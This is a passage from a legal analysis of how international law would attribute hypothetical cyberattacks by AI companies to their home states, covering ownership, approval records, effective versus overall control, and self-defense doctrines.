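The fund's vote does not let it direct B, but it may bring a state representative to shareholder meetings. Suppose the founder tells shareholders that he plans to disable a foreign competitor's power supply, and the fund's representative reports this to a ministry, which does nothing. The state has not given an order, so the attack is still B's. But the state clearly breached its duty to prevent harm, because it knew of a specific plan and could have stopped it. Such advance knowledge is more than the United States alleged against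 the Taliban in 2001.

A senior official may also have called the founder privately and told him to go ahead. If the victim can prove that the call was an instruction, the attack counts as the state's. The fund's shares would then be irrelevant, because the same call to a company with no state investor would have the same effect.

### Developer C: state ownership without state orders

A court has to ask what the state did as C's owner. That is the best reply to the many people who will think the result in C is wrong because the state owns the company that killed their citizens. If the minister responsible for C told its managers to attack, or voted the state's shares to make them do it, the attack is the state's. If the managers hid their plan from the minister, his position is much like that of a private owner whose employees have committed a crime.

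This could change if C's chairman is also a deputy minister and gave the order in that role, because an organ of the state would then have ordered the attack, whatever title was on the letter. The state's reaction also matters, because as owner it can dismiss the managers and shut down the servers the same day. If the attacks continue and the minister leaves the managers in place, his silence will look more like approval than a regulator's silence about a private firm would. Even so, approval alone is not adoption, so the victim would need evidence that the minister had decided to let the attacks continue.

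State ownership also does not determine whether a datacenter is a military objective in an existing war. C's datacenter is civilian if it serves only commercial customers. A's private datacenter is a military objective if it runs the army's targeting software, even though A's work in general remains private conduct.

### Developer D: approved and unapproved operations

Of the four companies, only D has records that might justify force before any damage occurs. If officials have approved an operation against a named power grid for the following night, they have chosen a target and decided to attack it, so a victim that obtained the approval could argue that an armed attack was imminent. A specification or a training log alone would not show that. Lawyers who reject anticipatory self-defense would still say the victim must wait for the attack.

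If D's engineers launch an attack that nobody approved, the choice between the effective control and overall control tests could decide whether the victim may strike the state's armed forces. Under the effective control test, the ministry's practice of approving each operation helps its case, because it suggests that the unapproved attack was outside the ministry's control, unless officials were supervising the system at the time. That argument would probably fail under the overall control test.

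The legal result is clearest for an approved attack by D, but the evidence may be the hardest to get, because records of such approvals are among a government's most closely guarded papers. From abroad, D may look like A, a private company with defense contracts whose details are secret. If a victim mistook A for D and responded with force, it would be attacking a state that had ordered nothing. Under Oil Platforms, it could not excuse the mistake by pointing out that the home state had hidden the truth.

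While the attacks continue, a victim that relies on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine may not have to decide which kind of company it faces before acting. It would have to prove that the company is attacking it and that the home state will not stop the attacks, but it would not have to prove that an official ordered them. It could then strike only the attacking system, not the ministry.
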